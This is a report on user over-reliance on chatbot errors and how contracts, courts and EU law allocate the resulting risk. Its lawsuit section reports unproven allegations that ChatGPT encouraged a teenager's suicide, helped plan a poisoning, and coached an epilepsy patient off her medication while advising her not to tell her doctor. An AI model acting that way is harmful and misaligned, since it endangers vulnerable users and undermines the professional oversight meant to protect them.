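On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors. When participants had to answer the questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

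The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, and the models answered only 50 to 63% of them correctly. Most participants lacked expert knowledge, and the models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old. People may do better on subjects they know, but they are most likely to ask a model about subjects they don't, as the woman did with her dose.

A wrong answer with a convincing explanation can leave people worse off than no answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants judged whether claims were true. On claims that ChatGPT had explained wrongly, participants who read its explanations were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had no help. The readers spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the correct ones, which suggests they hadn't noticed anything unusual.

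### Why users do worse than the model alone

Even users who know a model's true error rate may not know what will happen when they use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, and had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group could use any other method they would normally use at home, and most searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

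| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The group without a model was significantly better at naming a relevant condition and about as good at choosing what to do. People in this experiment therefore did no better with a fallible model than without one, although the case for letting adults decide depends on their doing better.

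Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Users often left out symptoms, and the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. They also suggested wrong conditions, and users chose poorly among the suggestions, leaving many correct ones out of their final answers. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

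The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether such improvements will help real users. They also had other models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, so a developer that tests a medical chatbot this way may overestimate how well it will work.

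A developer could truthfully tell users that its model identifies a relevant condition 95% of the time. But a user who accepted the risk on that basis would have been badly misinformed, because people using the model identified one about a third of the time. The developer would have had to test the model with real users to describe the risk she was taking.

### What reaches the users of an open-weight product

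The developer's information also has to reach the person who reads the answer. Someone who uses ChatGPT deals directly with OpenAI, which writes the notice, knows which model is running and can warn users when it discovers a fault. If the maker of the woman's health app buys access to a closed model, the maker receives the developer's information, and she learns only what the maker passes on.

The developer of an open-weight model usually publishes a model card, a document that describes the model's training, test results and known weaknesses. The card is public and often more detailed than anything a chatbot displays, but its readers are mainly the people who download the weights. A patient who types a question on her clinic's website has no reason to look for the card, and may not know which model the clinic uses. The card may also be out of date if the clinic has fine-tuned the model,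 or missing if the clinic downloaded a modified copy.

| | The developer's own app | A product built on a closed model's API | A product built on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which warning users see | The developer | Mainly the deployer | The deployer |
| Who can measure the product's own error rate | The developer | The deployer, until the model changes | The deployer, on a copy that stays the same |
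| Who can show users the model's confidence | The developer | The deployer, if the API supplies token probabilities | Whoever runs the weights |
| Who can warn users of a new fault | The developer | The deployer, once the developer tells it | The deployer, if it hears of the fault |

European law does little to ensure that users know the risk, because it exempts developers of open-source models without systemic risk from informing the companies that build on them. Those companies have to find the published information themselves.

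A disclaimer that developers train into a model's answers reaches the user directly. Sharma and colleagues tested models through APIs, so their results roughly indicate what users see when a deployer adds no warning of its own. However, all four of the 2025 models they tested were closed, so the 0.97% figure does not describe open-weight models from that year.

None of this proves that users of open-weight products know less about the risk. A clinic that has tested its own copy of a model can give patients a much more useful notice than "can make mistakes". It is unknown whether many deployers do this. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of chatbots that organisations offer to their customers or patients, and none that settles whether people check these chatbots' answers less carefully than ordinary search results. People might well check them less carefully, since they may reasonably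 take an answer on a clinic's website as the clinic's own.

### Whether experience and better design help

Chatbot users often say they have learned to be careful. In a survey described in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), only 8.5% of respondents said they rarely check answers. Many had learned to distrust particular things, especially calculations and references, after catching a chatbot making them up or getting them wrong. Knowing which answers to distrust is more useful than a general warning, and it supports the premise that at least some users understand the risk.

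*Vibe Visualizing* (2026), by contrast, describes a study in which researchers observed people with little experience of making charts as they used ChatGPT to produce them. Several voiced doubts, and one said that ChatGPT could "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong", but participants rarely checked its output. The two studies involved different people and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, researchers' observations are stronger evidence of how people check output than people's own reports.

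Familiarity can also make people less careful. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who reported more trust or familiarity did worse when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, while scepticism and digital literacy helped. One reason may be that users learn only from the errors they discover. Someone who catches an invented reference will check the next one, but a patient who takes slightly too much of a painkiller on a chatbot's advice and feels fine will wrongly conclude that the chatbot is reliable.

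Training does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all 44 had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

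Changes to the product look more promising. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, users who were told where a system tended to fail found more errors and relied on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Citing sources also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, probably because it made checking quicker. Explanations without sources could have the opposite effect, since they made wrong answers more persuasive as well as right ones. In the 2023 experiment on true and false claims, people who read relevant passages instead of ChatGPT's explanations were right about 54% of the claims that ChatGPT had explained wrongly.

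Showing users the model's uncertainty can help, depending on how it is shown. When Steyvers and colleagues considered only answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful one, people were better at judging which answers were right. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the correct one. Outside an experiment, the woman with the painkiller question could call a pharmacist if the model expressed doubt.

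*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which other ways of showing uncertainty had unwanted effects. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within an answer led them to follow fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking. A developer that adds such a feature therefore has to test whether users check the answers that need checking, since showing uncertainty may make them less careful.

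## What contracts and courts make of accepted risk

The argument that users accept the risk of errors resembles a legal doctrine called assumption of risk, under which someone who knew of a danger and freely chose to face it can lose the right to compensation. A person may accept the danger expressly, for example by signing a waiver before a parachute jump, or implicitly, by going ahead despite an obvious hazard. In many American states, implicit acceptance now reduces the compensation instead of defeating the whole claim. Courts often refuse to enforce waivers that cover gross negligence or essential services such as medical care.

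Companies add a second protection, the warranty disclaimer. A warranty is a promise about what someone is buying, and the law assumes some promises even if the seller doesn't state them, such as that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A seller who supplies something "as is" withdraws those assumed promises. A disclaimer is part of a contract, so it generally affects only people who agreed to it.

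Injured people often rely on claims that don't depend on a contract. In a negligence claim, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In a product liability claim, they must show that a product was defective, for instance because its design was unsafe or its warnings inadequate. Under strict product liability, the manufacturer has to pay even if it was careful.

### Cloud terms and open licences

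OpenAI and Anthropic offer their chatbots to consumers "as is" and put the risk of using them on the user. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also tell users not to rely on any answer without checking it independently. Both companies limit what they would pay. Suppose the woman who takes a blood thinner has paid $20 a month for a year when a wrong dose puts her in hospital. Under OpenAI's terms, which don't apply in most of Europe, the limit would be 12 months' fees, or $240. Under Anthropic's, it would be six months' fees, or $120. A free user's limit would be $100 with either company.

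OpenAI also requires most disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account. Both companies acknowledge that some places don't allow such limits, so the woman may be entitled to more than her contract provides.

Developers of open-weight models often use standard software licences. Under the MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for R1, the software comes "as is" and its authors accept no liability for any claim. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, also excludes warranties and most damages. Under its terms, users explicitly accept the risk of using the software, because they "assume any risks" associated with that use.

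| | OpenAI | Anthropic | MIT licence | Apache 2.0 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None | None | None |
| Most the company or author would pay | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Nothing | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| Who must cover the company's costs if outsiders sue it | Business users | All users | Nobody | Anyone who adds a warranty of their own, for claims arising from it |

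The clauses are similar, but someone who downloads weights under the MIT licence gets them free, while a subscriber to a cloud service pays. An "as is" clause is easier to justify for something free than for a paid service, although Anthropic states in its contract that it would not offer the service on these terms without the limits.

None of these documents binds a third party. If a nurse passes on a wrong dose from Claude, the patient has not agreed to the terms and can still sue Anthropic. Anthropic could then ask the nurse to cover its costs under the clause on third-party claims, as far as the law allows. Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's perspective and raised concerns about how they assign responsibility and liability.

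### How a warning helped OpenAI in Georgia

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The answer included an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters, a third party to the exchange, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

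- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
- He could not show any damages that the law would let him recover.

The warnings mattered most to the first ground. Riehl had seen several of them and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he also knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

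Walters had not accepted any risk, so this was not a case of assumption of risk. The warnings helped OpenAI because they made Riehl, the only reader, sceptical of the accusation, which therefore did no damage. If Riehl had believed it and published it, his familiarity with ChatGPT's mistakes would not have protected Walters. Goldman observes that bringing such claims is pointless if disclaimers always defeat them. Tedone doubts that courts will continue to give disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more.

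Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent facts. The court replied that this argument would make a developer liable for any mistake, however hard it had worked to prevent mistakes. Under negligence law, developers may therefore offer a fallible model if they take reasonable care. Walters gave no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts industry-leading. Goldman points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard that courts judge it by.

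The decision came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. Tedone's review, written more than a year later, mentions no appeal.

### How Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot, customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied. The airline refused because its policy, stated correctly on another page of the website, did not allow applications after travel.

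In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that a company carelessly gave false information on which a customer reasonably relied. It ordered Air Canada, the deployer, to pay the injured user C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. That reasoning is a problem for any deployer whose only precaution is a notice telling people to check the answers.

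The case leaves open whether a waiver would have protected Air Canada. The airline relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy, so it could not prove that defence. It also gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's technology, and the decision mentions no warning about the chatbot's accuracy. Unlike Riehl, Moffatt had no good reason to doubt what the chatbot said.

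### US suits that call chatbots defective products

Walters and Moffatt complained about particular false statements, but other people have sued over the chatbot's design. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app, and she sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies. Character Technologies argued that strict product liability did not apply because software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

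On 21 May 2025, two days after the ruling on Walters, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product insofar as the claims concerned its defects rather than the ideas expressed in it. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* notes that the case also raised the question of whether a company that supplies a language model can be liable as a component maker. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

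The distinction between design and expression is hard to apply when a model gives a wrong dose. The dose itself is expression, but how the developer trained the model and whether it checks medical answers before users see them are design decisions. In a related dispute over social media, a California judge let a verdict against Meta and YouTube stand in June 2026 because the harm came from the platforms' design. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that Meta expects to win on appeal.

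Most of the newer suits are against OpenAI. A San Francisco court is handling 12 of them together, according to Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Lawyers filed three more in the same court in October 2026, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old (IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026)). The suits below show the range of people who say they or their relatives were harmed. All the allegations are unproven.

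| Suit | Person harmed | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | User, aged 16 | ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life |
| Wan | User, aged 31 | ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from epilepsy medication, and she died |
| A Florida pastor | User | Wrong medical advice delayed his treatment until he had a blood clot in the lungs |
| Florida State University shooting | Third parties | ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman |
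| Gates | Third party | ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him |

The Wan case is the closest to the question about painkillers. The complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, alleges that GPT-4o drew up a schedule that reduced Bowen Wan's daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days, and advised her not to mention this to her doctor. OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT undermined the precaution OpenAI relied on.

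Her parents' lawyers also point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which let users override the guidance on medical advice but not the rule against reproducing copyrighted text. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a stricter safeguard and chose not to. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and noted that it had since withdrawn the model. It had not answered in court when IBTimes UK published its report.

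In the Raine case, OpenAI denies responsibility and blames the boy's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. That defence concerns how he used the product, not whether he accepted the risk of its errors. Accepted risk would be a weak defence anyway, because he was a minor.

Users' acceptance of risk is no defence against the families of people shot at Florida State University in 2025, who agreed to nothing. OpenAI argues instead that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots are not liable for criminals' use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). James Gates's suit also concerns alleged misuse. Prosecutors had dropped the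 charges against his wife for lack of evidence.

Eight state attorneys general also each sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A state that sues in its own name never agreed to the consumer terms, so the limits in those terms are of little use against it.

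### The EU's Product Liability Directive

In Europe, contracts matter less. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while its 1985 predecessor still covers older ones. The new directive defines software as a product. Its introduction, as reproduced by Lexaris, specifies that this includes software used through the cloud and that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

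Anyone who suffers covered harm from a defective product can claim compensation, whether or not they used it. They have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

No contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, so a clause like OpenAI's $100 limit would have no effect on such a claim. A warning can still matter, because courts consider a product's labelling and instructions when they decide how safe people could expect it to be. But they also consider foreseeable use, which makes it harder for a company to say that nobody should have asked its chatbot a medical question. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week.

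The second way is closer to assumption of risk. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. If the court valued the woman's injury at €100,000 and found her 20% responsible for ignoring a clear instruction to call a pharmacist, she would receive €80,000.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover a damaged reputation, an overpriced airline ticket or a lost chance at a job. In Europe, Walters, Moffatt and a wrongly rejected job applicant would each need a legal basis other than the directive for a claim.

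A wrong dose may raise a further problem, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that its model's answer is like that advice. The woman could reply that the answer came from software, which is a product, and that a safer design would have caught the error. Courts will have to decide which argument is stronger.

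The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights for research would probably qualify. A company that publishes weights for free but sells access to the same model has a weaker case, because free supply can also be commercial. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) adds that exchanging software for personal data sometimes counts as commercial activity. It is also doubtful whether weights count as free and open-source software if their licence restricts large businesses, as Kimi K3's does.

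### One wrong dose, two supply chains

Suppose the woman lives in the EU, follows a wrong answer about painkillers and needs hospital treatment for internal bleeding. Suppose also that the product is new enough for the directive to apply and that a court accepts the answer as evidence of a defect.

If she used a closed model through its developer's own app, the developer is the manufacturer and has to compensate her. It is still liable even if it proves that the error first appeared in a later update, because it remains responsible for the updates it supplies. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the model's test results on questions about drugs. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

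Now suppose a small company downloaded an open-weight model under the MIT licence, fine-tuned it and sold her a subscription to a health app built on it. The company is the app's manufacturer, so it is liable for the whole product, including a faulty model. It can't reduce her compensation by blaming the model's developer, and the licence's "as is" clause doesn't affect her claim.

She may also be able to claim against the developer of the weights, as the maker of a defective component, but only if the developer supplied them commercially. The developer could defend itself by showing that the fault probably came from the app maker's fine-tuning.

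| | Developer's own closed app | Paid app built on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to compensate her | The developer | The app maker |
| Can the model's developer be liable too? | It is the same company | Yes, if it supplied the weights commercially and they were already defective |
| Can a contract exclude her claim? | No | No |
| Who has the records of her conversation? | The developer | The app maker, if it kept them |

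An app maker that has compensated an injured user may want the model's developer to contribute. The directive bars liability waivers only in relation to the injured person, so the MIT licence could still leave the app maker to bear the full amount, depending on national law. If a court awards the user €100,000 and the app maker goes bankrupt with €30,000 and no insurance, she could lose €70,000. A large cloud developer is much more likely to be able to pay.

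The result is different again if she downloads the weights and runs them herself. If their developer is exempt, nobody has sold her anything and she bears the loss. This is the only case in which the directive gives roughly the same result as the argument from accepted risk. But if a nurse used either paid product and passed the wrong dose to a patient, the patient could claim just as the woman could.

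In the United States the outcome is less predictable. OpenAI or Anthropic could invoke the liability limits in its terms against a user, and a court would have to decide whether state law allows them. An app maker could be held liable for its chatbot's errors, as Air Canada was, and the model's supplier might face a claim as a component maker, as Google did.

### American proposals to bar waivers

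The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems and restrict developers' use of contract terms that waive or limit that claim. Like the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

A ban on waivers would mainly help users and deployers who have agreed to a developer's terms. It would change little for the families in the Florida State University suits, who never agreed to any terms. A federal definition of AI systems as products, however, would help them answer OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT isn't a product.

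The effect of such a ban on open-weight models would depend on its wording. The MIT licence includes a liability waiver, so a ban without exceptions could expose a student who publishes a small model free of charge to liability. The EU avoids this by exempting non-commercial open-source software from the whole directive. American lawmakers could use a similar exemption, but they would face the same question about companies that publish weights as part of a business.

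### Whether liability would deter open release

The EU's exemption responds to a worry that liability would deter open-source development. The original 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, exempted non-commercial open-source software "in order not to hamper innovation or research". Developers who give weights away have no income from them to pay claims or buy insurance, and don't know who will use them or for what. If they were liable for every product others built with the weights, they might reasonably decide not to publish.

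Supporters of liability can reply that the seller of the product should pay. Suppose errors in a free model cause €10 million of harm a year across 1,000 paid health apps, each with 5,000 customers. That bill could ruin the model's developer, but split evenly among the sellers it comes to €10,000 each, or €2 per customer, which they can add to the price. The sellers also know that their customers will ask about doses, and can test the model on those questions before offering it.

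The reply is convincing for faults that come from how a seller uses a model, but weaker for faults in the weights themselves. If 1,000 sellers each have to spend €20,000 to find the same fault, they spend €20 million in total, whereas the developer might have found it for €100,000. A developer that can never be liable has no legal reason to spend that money. This supports the EU's compromise, in which a developer that supplies weights commercially can be liable alongside the seller, while a volunteer cannot.

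Liability for sellers could still discourage open release indirectly. An app maker that expects to pay for a model's errors may prefer a closed model whose developer agrees by contract to share the cost. Or it might pay for better documentation and testing of open-weight models, which would make them safer to use.

Making sellers liable also does not address misuse by someone who runs a private copy, because there is no seller. A fraud victim could sue the fraudster if they could find him, but would have a product liability claim against the developer only if the weights were a commercial product and a court considered them defective. Courts have not yet decided whether weights are defective because anyone can remove their safeguards.

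The directive may help to provide evidence of how strongly liability deters developers. The European Commission has to report on the directive's costs and benefits by 9 December 2030, including whether companies can get insurance against liability claims.
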